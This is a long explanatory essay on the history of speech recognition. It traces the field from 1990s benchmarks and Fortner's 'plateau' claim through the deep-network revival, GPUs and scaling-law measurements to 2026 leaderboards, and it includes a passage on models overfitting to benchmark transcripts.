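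In a companion paper, *Speech Technology in the Year 2001*, Levinson and Frank Fallside suggest that the change might be to build machines that learn to speak and listen by interacting with people and their surroundings, rather than to work out how spoken language functions and then program it. They call the idea highly speculative and not yet feasible. They also predict that the colloquium's participants will most likely not live to see a machine that speaks as people do.

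On one test, machines caught up with people much sooner than Levinson expected. In 2016, 23 years after the colloquium, Microsoft researchers, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*, measured professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. The professionals got 5.9% of words wrong when strangers discussed a set topic and 11.3% wrong when friends and relatives talked freely. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors on both, and it transcribed the speech without first working out what the speakers meant.

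However, Levinson's forecast covered ordinary talk in ordinary surroundings, and its date is 2033 at the earliest. Microsoft's *Human Parity in Speech Recognition* calls the goal a moving target and lists meetings with several speakers, noise and distant microphones among the conditions that make it harder. The optimists of 1993 were closer than Levinson on transcription, but he was right that the methods of the day would not be enough. The 2016 system depended on a kind of neural network that nobody could have trained in 1993.

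### How the tests became harder

Progress in these years is usually shown with a chart of NIST's results. One version, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, has an axis from 1988 to 2003 and plots different kinds of speech separately. These kinds include read sentences with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words, spontaneous questions about air travel, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. As recognisers improved on one kind, researchers moved on to a harder one.

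Error rates hardly seem to fall when the series are joined together, because each harder test pushes them back up, and each series on its own ends when the testing stops. The tests differed enormously in vocabulary size, from ten words to more than 65,000 across the six collections on which Lippmann (1997) compared people and machines.

Industry still expected a lot from hardware. *When Users Talk, Computers Listen* (eWeek, October 2001) named speech recognition as one of the most anticipated beneficiaries of faster processors. Alex Acero, a speech researcher at Microsoft, said that hardware, especially in small handheld devices, "just can't deliver" the processing that recognition needs. Microsoft's prototype notepad made the task easier. If the user tapped the "To:" field before speaking, the program had to match the sound only against names in the address book. Acero hoped that within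 five years people would complain if they lost speech recognition.

### Fortner's plateau

In *Rest in Peas*, the journalist Robert Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, at 80%, well short of the 98% that people could reach, and that "adding data or computing power made no difference". According to the essay, researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked again in 2006 and found no change. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and NIST had stopped testing conversational speech.

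Fortner credited the progress of the 1980s and 1990s mainly to "freakishly faster computers" and the growing supply of digital text. But Fortner argued that this source of progress was exhausted, because sound and word statistics alone do not carry enough information and a machine would have to understand what people mean. Levinson had said something similar in 1993.

Others drew conclusions about hardware from the essay. Jeff Atwood, the author of Coding Horror, contrasted the stalled accuracy with "ridiculous" increases in computing power over the decade. EconLog (2010), an economics blog, concluded that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems, and cited speech recognition as evidence against forecasting machine intelligence from hardware trends.

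Critics first objected to the chart. Mark Bahner, a reader of EconLog, pointed out that Fortner had plotted only NIST's series for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and that this series ended in 2002. Another conversational series ran to 2004 and was still improving. A reader of Coding Horror made the same complaint and added that the last plotted result was more than eight years old. Fortner himself wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002. Because his line goes flat in 2001 and ends in 2002, it is very weak evidence of a plateau lasting to 2010.

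Bahner also made the weaker argument that unchanged speech software would surely improve dramatically with far more memory and a faster processor. This was probably wrong for the recognisers of the time, because most of their mistakes were model errors.

Other replies concerned the task. In one, quoted in the VoxForge forum thread *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), Jeff Foley of Nuance, the company that sold Dragon, wrote that an accuracy figure is useless without a definition of the task, and that dictation into a close microphone by a known speaker did far better than 80%. Fortner had indeed mixed different tasks. In the middle of a history of dictation products, the essay says that recognition was "90% wrong in 1993", a figure that cannot apply to the read speech on which laboratories had just cut their errors fivefold.

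Pieraccini, by then chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, answered in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. Pieraccini agreed that DARPA had cut some funding for dialogue systems, but said it had then started a large programme to interpret speech and text in several languages, mostly for security purposes. Scores on a test in the chart may therefore have stopped improving because people and money moved to other problems. Yet Pieraccini did not expect the existing methods to produce anything like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and thought that would have to wait until "some smart kid" at a university worked out a smarter method.

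Atwood's own post contains a little evidence that speech recognition was still improving. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem about voice recognition to a computer, which turned "it tries to understand" into "it tries to oven". When Bliss read the poem again in 2008, after spending five minutes training the program to recognize the voice, the program got all but two words right. One speaker reading one poem proves little, and the improvement may have come from new software, the training or a better microphone as easily as from a faster processor.

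### How much of the plateau was real?

Later figures for telephone conversations give a better idea of what happened after 2001. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a 2017 IBM paper by Saon, Kurata and colleagues, says in its abstract that error rates on Switchboard had been 14% "just a few years ago", before deep learning brought them down to 5.8%. The abstract does not date the 14%, but since it was the rate before deep learning, it belongs to around 2010. If Fortner's 20% for 2001 is comparable, recognisers made about 30% fewer errors after roughly nine years.

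That progress was very slow by the field's earlier standards. A fall from 20% to 14% in nine years is about 4% fewer errors each year. The fivefold fall that Makhoul and Schwartz reported for the years up to 1993 is about 28% fewer each year, though on easier speech. Recognition of conversational speech had also improved quickly before Fortner's date. McAllaster and Gillick's work of the late 1990s started from an error rate of about 48% on telephone conversations, twice that of the Cambridge system in 2002. The recordings differ, so the ratios are only rough. But most of the fall between the late 1990s and 2010 came by 2002, so comparing only those two dates makes the later years look better than they were.

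Fortner was therefore wrong that accuracy had stopped improving, though progress had slowed badly. The essay also overstated the gap between machines and people. It compared 80% accuracy for machines with 98% for people, which implies that machines made ten times as many errors. Microsoft later measured a 5.9% error rate for professionals on conversations between strangers, and a 20% error rate is between three and four times as high.

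Huang, Baker and Reddy give the usual rule that the computation available at a given cost doubles every 12 to 18 months, which implies a 64- to 512-fold increase over nine years. Errors fell by about 30% over nine years in which researchers also worked on methods, so computing power was clearly not the only thing limiting recognisers. But a chart of error rates over time cannot show that more computing power made no difference, because it does not show what the same researchers would have achieved with the machines of 2001.

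In 1993, the evidence that more training data helped was already mixed. On a collection of naval queries with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, quadrupling the training speech halved the error rate, though Makhoul and Schwartz suspected that this was partly because the test and training sentences followed the same patterns. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, doubling the training speech didn't significantly improve results. They thought more data might help more if the models also grew more complex. They also reported that adding neural networks to hidden Markov models had reduced errors by 10 to 20%, and that limited computing power had kept researchers from making full use of such methods.

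## What ended the slow years: a new method, more data or more computing power?

Between 2009 and 2012, several research groups replaced one part of the hidden Markov model recogniser with a neural network, and in the best case the word error rate fell by a third. The dictionary, the language model and the search stayed almost the same. Other researchers had proposed this change about twenty years earlier, but it had not displaced the older method.

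### A neural network in place of the bell curves

The neural network replaced the bell curves in scoring each slice of sound. The bell curves had estimated how probable the slice was for each state. The network instead takes the sound as input and gives the probability of each state, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 for the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are called *hidden layers*. During training, a program feeds the network slices labelled with the correct state and slightly adjusts every weight after each small batch to make the correct states more probable. The labels come from an older recogniser, which matches each training recording to its transcript.

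The hidden Markov model still needs the probability of the sound given the state, not of the state given the sound. Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, explain the conversion, which uses Bayes' rule:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by how often that state occurs in the training data. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 to a vowel state that makes up 6% of all slices, and 0.20 to a consonant state that makes up 1%. The consonant state scores higher, at 0.20/0.01 = 20 compared with 0.30/0.06 = 5 for the vowel state.

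Bourlard and Morgan described this arrangement in 1989 in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*. They also gave the network a sliding window of neighbouring slices instead of one slice at a time. A companion paper, Morgan and Bourlard's *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, shows why earlier methods could not do the same. It coded each slice of one German speaker's voice as one of 132 standard patterns, and the task was to identify which of 50 speech sounds each slice belonged to. A window of nine slices can contain 132⁹ combinations of patterns, so a table with a separate probability for each combination and each sound would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. A network with 20 hidden units needed only about 25,000 weights. It identified 62.7% of the test slices correctly, compared with 53.0% for the best classical method, which was restricted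 to one slice.

Bell curves do not need such a table, but the usual kind assumes that the numbers it receives vary independently, and the numbers from neighbouring slices do not. Bell curves therefore benefit much less from a wide window, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. A network can learn weights that allow for the dependence between slices.

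A lack of data limited the networks of 1989. Morgan and Bourlard had 100 training sentences, or 26,767 slices. With 200 hidden units instead of 20, their network got more of the training slices right (86.7%) but fewer of the test slices (59.6%). It was *overfitting*, or learning details of the training recordings that do not recur in other recordings.

### "Size matters"

By 1998 researchers had more than a thousand times as much speech. Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, varied both the size of the network and the amount of training data on DARPA's broadcast news task. The network had one large hidden layer, a window of nine slices and 54 outputs, one for each speech sound. Larger networks and more data together lowered the error rate. Slides from a talk, Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, give these figures:

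| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% |

The last step also used better labels, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to size. Ellis and Morgan found diminishing returns from doubling both the network and the data in the largest systems. Doubling both quadruples the arithmetic for each pass through the data. In a September talk, Ellis (1998) reported an error rate of about 40% with 200,000 parameters and 4 million slices, and about 33% with 800,000 parameters and 16 million slices. The larger system made about 18% fewer errors but needed 16 times the arithmetic, and training took 11 days on special hardware.

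Ellis and Morgan also asked how best to use a fixed amount of training time. The arithmetic is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of slices, so a larger network has to be trained on fewer slices. A network that is too large is trained on too little speech to set its weights well, while one that is too small cannot make use of the speech it gets. The best balance in their experiments was about 25 slices per parameter.

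The networks were improving steadily but were far behind the best systems. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) reports that the group's full system, which combined several neural models, had error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two sets of recordings in NIST's 1998 test. The best rivals reached 13.8% and 12.4%. Other groups had worked hard on adapting their models to each speaker and recording. Ellis thought this typically removed 10 to 20% of errors, which would not have been enough to close the gap.

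Around 1999, many researchers stopped using networks to score the states and instead used them to supply extra inputs to bell-curve models. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2011) attributes this partly to a wish to keep using techniques others had developed for hidden Markov models. It adds that bell-curve models were easier to adapt to new speakers and much easier to train on many computers at once.

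### The results of 2009 to 2012

The revival began with the small task of identifying speech sounds, rather than words, in a standard collection of recordings called TIMIT. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks with several hidden layers on these recordings. Their best network got 23.0% of the sounds wrong in 2009, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the error a lot, but the test error levelled off after the fourth.

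They used a technique called *pre-training*. They first trained the network without labels, one layer at a time, so that each layer modeled the patterns in the layer below. Ordinary training then started from these weights instead of random ones. Many people had found networks with more than two hidden layers difficult to train, and pre-training seemed to solve the problem.

Dahl and colleagues then moved to a large vocabulary, with 24 hours of spoken business searches from Microsoft's Bing service. A carefully trained bell-curve system got 63.8% of queries completely right, while a network with five hidden layers got 69.6%.

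The biggest gain came from changing the network's outputs. Earlier networks, such as Ellis and Morgan's, usually identified speech sounds without considering neighbouring sounds. Bell-curve recognisers modelled each sound in context and merged similar states to keep the number manageable. When Dahl and colleagues used 761 such merged states as the outputs of a network with one hidden layer, its accuracy on development recordings rose from 59.3% to 68.1%, compared with 65.5% for the bell-curve system. Going from one hidden layer to five added only 2.2 points.

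On telephone conversations, extra layers mattered far more. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the word error rate on one part of a NIST test from 27.4% to 18.5%. They trained on 309 hours from Switchboard, the collection behind Fortner's plateau. A follow-up paper, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, breaks down the improvement on a second test:

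| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Bell curves | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice at a time | 26.0% |
| Same, with five neighbouring slices on each side | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, same number of parameters | 17.1% |
| Same, trained again with labels from the network | 16.4% |
| Same, with about two thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% |

The network was slightly better than the bell curves with the window, but worse without it. The largest gain came from arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers instead of one, which hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. Making the single layer much wider, with 16,000 units, only reduced the error rate from 22.4% to 22.1%. Most of the speakers in this second test also appear in the training recordings, but the gains were nearly the same on the first test, which had no such overlap.

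Deeper neural networks seem to help because real speech violates the independence assumption of the hidden Markov model. In a 2016 talk at Cambridge, Steven Wegmann described work with Suman Ravuri that applied the earlier resampling method to neural networks. When the slices were independent, deeper networks had little advantage. Their advantage grew as the slices became more dependent, though all the networks still made many more errors on realistic speech.

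The joint review collected results from five large tasks. It reports for Bing the share of queries with at least one error, and for the other tasks the word error rate.

| Task | Training speech for the network | Network | Bell curves, same speech | Bell curves, more speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 hours | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
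| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

The networks made fewer errors in all five comparisons, but the well-known one-third reduction was the largest. On broadcast news, where IBM's bell-curve system already adapted to each speaker, the network removed only about 7% of the errors.

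### What graphics processors changed

A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because training on a batch of slices consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Dahl and colleagues needed about four days to train their best system from scratch on a workstation with one GPU. The GPU made training about 30 times faster, so they estimated that training would have taken about three months without it.

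Laboratories could not easily get the same speed by adding ordinary computers. Each batch changes the weights that the next batch starts from, so the batches have to run in order. Even when Seide and colleagues added a second GPU to the same machine, training became only 25% faster. Bell-curve models, the older method, did not have this problem, and laboratories could divide their training among a whole cluster. For years, bell-curve models could therefore use far more of a laboratory's computing power than neural networks could, until GPUs provided a kind that neural networks could use.

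Almost all the extra computing went into training. Without a GPU, Dahl's five-layer system took 0.67 seconds to transcribe a second of speech and the bell-curve system took 0.54, so the five-layer system's transcripts were not better because it spent much longer on each recording.

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that they could not run enough experiments to learn which parts of their method were responsible for its success. Much of the method was guesswork, and later work showed that some of the guesses were wrong.

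Pre-training, the invention that started the revival, is the clearest example. On the telephone task it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less with five or more layers. Deng and colleagues write that it is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech. Training can start from random weights instead, as long as they are neither too large nor too small.

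### Old methods on new machines

Researchers from 2009 to 2012 routinely ran the old methods on the new machines, because they needed something to compare their networks with. These comparisons make it easier to separate the contribution of the methods from that of the machines. The bell-curve systems were built in the same years and the same laboratories as the networks, and they did worse on the same recordings every time.

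Using more computing power to train a larger bell-curve model on the same recordings would not have helped much either. The telephone system, trained on 309 hours of speech, used 40 bell curves per state, and Seide and colleagues found no benefit from using more under standard training.

More computing power did help the older models when it came with more data. The same laboratory's best bell-curve system learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, had more than twice as many parameters as the network, adapted to each speaker and combined the results of several passes. Its error rate was 18.6%, almost the same as the network's 18.5%. So the older method could still improve a great deal, but it needed over six times as much transcribed speech to match the network. Google's bell-curve system had far more training speech than the network and still made about 30% more errors, which suggests that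 the older method would have remained less accurate once networks also had thousands of hours to learn from.

The Bing result also counts against data as the main explanation. The network beat its rival with 24 hours of speech, a sixth of what Ellis had used in 1998. In later work on the Bing task, doubling the transcribed speech to 48 hours raised accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%, so more data did help. But the networks did not need more speech than researchers had in 1998 to overtake bell curves.

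A second comparison tests a 1990s-style neural design on the machines of 2010. Dahl's network with one hidden layer and context-free outputs, which was close to Ellis and Morgan's design, scored 59.3%, well below the bell curves' 65.5%. Increasing its hidden layer from 1,500 to 2,000 units had raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so faster machines alone would probably not have made that design competitive.

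### New methods on old machines

Nobody ran the opposite experiment of training a deep network with context-dependent outputs on the hardware of 1998, but the number of weights and slices gives a rough estimate of how long it would have taken. Ellis's largest network had about 2.4 million weights, judging by the sizes of its layers, and trained on 32 million slices in 21 days. The deep network for telephone speech had 45 million weights and trained on about 111 million slices, which is some 64 times as much arithmetic per pass. With the same number of passes, training it on the 1998 hardware would have taken almost four years.

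The Bing network was much smaller. Its five-layer version needed only about twice as much arithmetic per pass as Ellis's largest network, so a laboratory could have trained one in months. The version with one hidden layer had about as many weights as Ellis's network and used about a quarter as many slices. It already beat the bell curves on the Bing task, so 1998 hardware could have run at least this experiment.

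Seide and colleagues write that researchers had long believed a network could not accurately distinguish thousands of context-dependent states. This belief was the main obstacle to that experiment. Earlier attempts had split the problem into smaller ones, first identifying the sound and then its context, but the gains were small. The belief was reasonable enough given the hardware of the time. Connecting Ellis's 8,000 hidden units to the 9,304 states of the later telephone system would have taken 74 million weights, about 30 times as many as Ellis's whole network had.

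A laboratory that had tried it with fewer states in 1999 would probably have reduced its errors, but not by a third. On telephone speech, a network with a single hidden layer and all 9,304 states beat the bell curves by only 1.2 percentage points on one test and 1.7 on the other. The large improvement also required several hidden layers, and nobody knows whether the small deep networks that 1999 hardware could train would have improved accuracy enough to keep people interested.

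The researchers emphasise different causes. Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the window of neighbouring slices and the context-dependent states, both choices of method. Deng and colleagues name depth, the larger number of outputs, and the combination of sensible starting weights and much faster hardware. Maas and colleagues put more weight on scale, describing the new systems as quite similar to the old neural ones but with more computing power, more training speech and better training techniques. They say the largest difference by far is in size and structure, and that the new networks have 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the original ones.

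The measurements support parts of all three accounts. The window was an old idea. The context-dependent outputs were new to neural networks but feasible on a small scale, while training deep networks on hundreds of hours of speech was impractical without the new machines. Computing power therefore limited the neural approach in a way that it did not limit the bell-curve systems. This was hard to see in 1999, when the neural systems were performing worse.

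## Has the error kept falling as speech systems have grown?

After 2012, developers trained larger neural networks on more recordings, and recognisers made fewer errors. Errors fell regularly enough for researchers to describe the trend with a simple formula. The decline has slowed on clear English speech, where few errors remain, but it has slowed much less on languages with little recorded speech.

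### A learning curve from Baidu

The formula is a *power law*. For training data, it has this form:

word error rate = A × (hours of training speech)^(−b)

Researchers fit A and b to their measurements. The exponent b determines how quickly the error falls. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error rate by 10^(−b), whether from 100 hours to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase halves the error rate.

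Amodei and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, measured such a curve at the Chinese company Baidu. Their network produced letters without a hidden Markov model or a pronunciation dictionary, though a separate language model still helped choose the words. They kept the network at 68 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained it on random samples of their English recordings.

| Training speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
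|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 hours | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 hours | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 hours | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 hours | 8.46% | 13.59% |

The Baidu team summarised this as about 40% fewer errors for each tenfold increase in data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22. From an error rate of 13.80% at 1,200 hours, that rule predicts 8.3% at 12,000 hours, close to the measured 8.46%. But the first tenfold increase, from 120 to 1,200 hours, removed 53% of the errors on ordinary recordings. Each doubling removed about 20% of the errors at the start but 11% at the end, so the 40% rule fits only the range from 1,200 to 12,000 hours.

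The fixed size of the network may explain some of this slowdown. In a separate test with the full dataset, increasing one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error rate from 10.59% to 7.78%. Training computation increased in both tests, since it grows with both the size of the network and the amount of data.

Even if the error rate follows a power law perfectly, reducing it further takes much more data. If the 40% rule had continued to hold, Baidu would have needed 120,000 hours of speech to reach an error rate of 5.1% and 1.2 million hours to reach 3.0%.

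### Separating data, size and computation

Another Baidu team, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), let the network grow along with the data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained on samples of the same 11,940 hours and looked for the best network size for each sample. They measured errors in characters rather than words and found an exponent of 0.299, so each tenfold increase in data halved the error. Two quite different network designs had the same exponent. In their other tests too, a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. At this slope, a design that removes a fifth of the errors helps about as much as doubling the data.

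When the team kept the network's size fixed, the curve levelled off. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Someone who tested only the smaller network could have concluded that training on more than 170 hours would not improve speech recognition. Makhoul and Schwartz had suspected something similar in 1993, when doubling the training speech for a hidden Markov model made no significant difference.

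In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021), at Amazon, varied data, network size and computation separately. Their networks learned to predict the next few slices of sound from the preceding ones, rather than to transcribe speech. They trained the networks on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands without transcripts and measured the prediction error, or *loss*. With the network fixed at 11 layers, varying the data from 180 to 11,500 hours gave an exponent of 0.019. With the data fixed at 23,000 hours, varying the network from 2 to 11 layers gave an exponent of 0.016. By their estimate, reducing the loss by 5% took 14 times as much data or a network about 25 times as large.

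More training computation helped much more when Droppo and Elibol could choose the best combination of network size and data for each budget. For the better of two designs, each doubling of computation cut the gap between the loss and its estimated floor by about 13%. These rates are not comparable with Baidu's, because a small improvement in predicting sound could improve transcripts a lot or hardly at all. Droppo and Elibol left the relationship between the two to later work.

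Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the measurements to far more speech in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, training OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the internet. They compared languages within this one model and found that the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training speech, an exponent of 0.25. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the languages also differed in other ways. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than the trend implied, perhaps because they have their own scripts and little in common with the European languages that dominated the data.

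They also ran an experiment, training a network of 769 million parameters on samples of different sizes:

| Training speech | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 hours | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 hours | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 hours | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 hours | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 hours | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 hours | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first 16-fold increase removed more than 60% of the errors in both columns. The last increase, of 12.5-fold, removed 9% of the errors in English and 20% in the other languages. Radford and colleagues offered two explanations. The network might have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the data, or recognisers might be approaching the limit of what more data can do.

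In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of sizes. They trained seven networks, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours of speech in about 150 languages. All the networks had the same number of training steps, so the larger ones used more computation. The average error rate on six English tests fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. Each doubling of size removed about 16% of the errors up to 2 billion parameters, but only about 5% from there to 9 billion. On clean audiobooks, the 18-billion network was no better than the 9-billion one. Larger networks still helped with English in general, but each further improvement took much more computation.

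The same study came closest to varying data alone. Chen and colleagues kept the network at 1 billion parameters and the number of training steps constant, so smaller datasets were repeated more often. Most languages improved as the data grew from 11,250 to 180,000 hours, but Korean, Polish and Dutch soon levelled off. They improved a lot again when the team added 180,000 hours from YouTube.

Chen and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind soon stops helping and that variety matters. The Korean result is weak evidence for this, because the YouTube recordings also increased the amount of Korean speech nearly twelvefold. The Dutch result is better evidence, because an increase that less than doubled the amount of speech helped more than the eightfold increase before it. Baidu's team suspected in 2015 that new speakers, microphones and background noises might matter as much as extra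 hours.

In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, using computation for a larger network reduced errors more than using it for a wider search. They gave networks of different sizes about the same amount of computation for each answer, so the smaller ones could search more widely. On a harder set of audiobooks, the smallest network kept ten candidate transcripts and had an error rate of 8.33%, while the 9-billion-parameter network kept only one and had an error rate of 4.52%.

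### How speech became an argument for scale

Dario Amodei, the first-named author of the Deep Speech 2 paper, later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent advocate of scaling. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he traced his belief in scaling to his work at Baidu, which was his first experience of AI research. The group had plenty of data and graphics processors, and his task was to build the best possible speech recogniser rather than to come up with a clever new idea, as an academic might.

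Amodei said he tried the simplest experiments, such as adding layers, training for longer, and adding new data while repeating it less. He saw "very consistent patterns" but at first assumed they applied only to speech or to a narrow class of models. Then, shortly before OpenAI was founded, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him "the models, they just want to learn". From 2014 to 2017 Amodei tried scaling on other problems, including the video game Dota and robotics, and saw the same patterns.

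Amodei was recalling this years later, and his company depends on scaling, but the Baidu measurements support what he said about speech. In 2010, Fortner had cited speech recognition as a field where more data and computing power made no difference. Within about five years, Amodei had concluded the opposite from work in the same field. Fortner was looking at hidden Markov models, which had gained little from extra data unless they also became much larger, while Amodei was looking at neural networks, which kept improving as the data and the networks grew.

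The patterns in speech recognition did not prove that the same would happen in other areas of AI. Amodei himself told Patel that scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" with no satisfying explanation, and that specific abilities were much harder to predict than average loss.

### What human parity meant

Baidu's team also compared Deep Speech 2 with people, paying two online workers to transcribe each clip and using the better transcript. The system made fewer errors than the workers on three of four sets of read speech. On clean audiobook recordings, for example, it got 5.33% of words wrong, compared with 5.83% for the workers. But on real recordings from buses, cafes and streets, it got 21.79% wrong, compared with 11.84% for the workers.

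By 2021 the best error rate on those audiobooks was 1.4%, about a quarter of Deep Speech 2's. The Deep Speech 2 team had wrongly suspected that a general system had little room left to improve on clean read speech.

Yet systems with superhuman scores still did worse than people in other settings. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because the machines had usually trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, while people came to it unprepared. They compared Whisper, which had not trained on any of the test collections, with a model trained on audiobooks. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings, but on 13 other test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and the audiobook model 29.3%.

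Microsoft's 2016 claim of human parity on telephone conversations has the same weakness, because its recogniser was trained on similar conversations. Six years later, Whisper, which had no such training, got 13.8% of words wrong on calls between strangers and 17.6% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft had measured 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The scoring rules differed somewhat, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a system could match humans on one familiar test without matching them on telephone speech generally.

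On 25 recordings, including broadcasts, calls and meetings, Whisper's error rate came within a fraction of a percentage point of that of professional transcribers. This is better evidence of near-human accuracy in English, though the sample is small.

### Recognition in 2026

Error rates on easier speech are now very low. In September 2026, the Chinese company StepFun took first place on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with an error rate of 1.7%, according to *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The company's previous model scored 4.7%. The ranking covers systems that transcribe finished recordings rather than live speech. Its tests differ from those of the Open ASR Leaderboard, where the best average error rate on short English recordings was 5.42% in March.

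Size no longer determines the ranking of the leading English systems. In the March results from Srivastav and colleagues, an NVIDIA model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average error rate of 6.05% on short English recordings, compared with 6.62% for a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. IBM's newer 1-billion-parameter model also beat its older 8-billion-parameter one. These models differ in design and training data as well as size, so the comparison shows that better methods or data can make up for a large difference in size, but not that extra parameters are useless.

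The larger Mistral model had an error rate of 3.70% across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, compared with 4.81% for NVIDIA's multilingual version of the small model. Adding 24 languages had also made the NVIDIA model's English slightly worse. Long English recordings remain harder than short ones. The best system got 7.32% of words wrong on them, and the best open system got 9.73% wrong.

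Some of the gains on public tests may not carry over to other speech. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models, mainly on recordings of the European Parliament. These recordings are one of the eight collections in the leaderboard's English average. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the words in the official transcripts are wrong, so a recogniser that wrote down exactly what speakers said would still be given an error rate of about 3%. For example, where a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", the official transcript has only "Mr President".

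The highest-scoring models often reproduced such mistakes. Some even filled in the correct number after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. This behaviour often weakened with new speakers from the same parliament, which suggests that the models recognise features of the test recordings and switch to the test's conventions. This may not make their ordinary transcription worse, but their scores overstate how good it is.

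### The errors that remain

Error rates for rare languages have fallen with both larger models and more data. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the average error rate for the 50 languages with the least training speech, under 35 hours each, fell from 59% with a 1-billion-parameter network to 45% with a 9-billion-parameter one. A transcript with almost every second word wrong is still of little use. Some recognisers now cover more than 1,600 languages, but that doesn't mean they transcribe all of them well. Whisper's results suggest that a few hundred more hours of speech could considerably reduce errors in such languages, while adding almost nothing to the total cost of training.

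Larger models were also better at matching sounds to the correct written form. On Mandarin from Taiwan, the character error rate fell from 50.2% for the smallest network to 18.7% for the largest. When Chen and colleagues ignored differences between ways of writing the same sounds, size made little difference, because the small networks recognized the sounds well enough but often produced the wrong characters.

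Noise, distance and overlapping voices are still difficult. Radford and colleagues report that Whisper got 16.9% of words wrong in meetings recorded with close microphones and 36.4% with a distant one. Its varied training data helped a great deal, since the model trained on audiobooks got 67.6% wrong with the distant microphone. *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (SpaceXAI, 2026) says that most models do well on clean recordings of one speaker but struggle with bad phone lines, competing voices and local accents. SpaceXAI was advertising a product trained on noisy live recordings, so this is not independent evidence. The Open ASR Leaderboard has no separate category for overlapping speech, so its averages do not show how quickly that problem is shrinking.

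Speech systems are also weak at transcribing exact values such as email addresses and file paths. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 such values. The best system preserved 91.8% of the values, but no system got every value right in more than 68.7% of recordings. A system's word error rate was a poor guide to how well it preserved these values.

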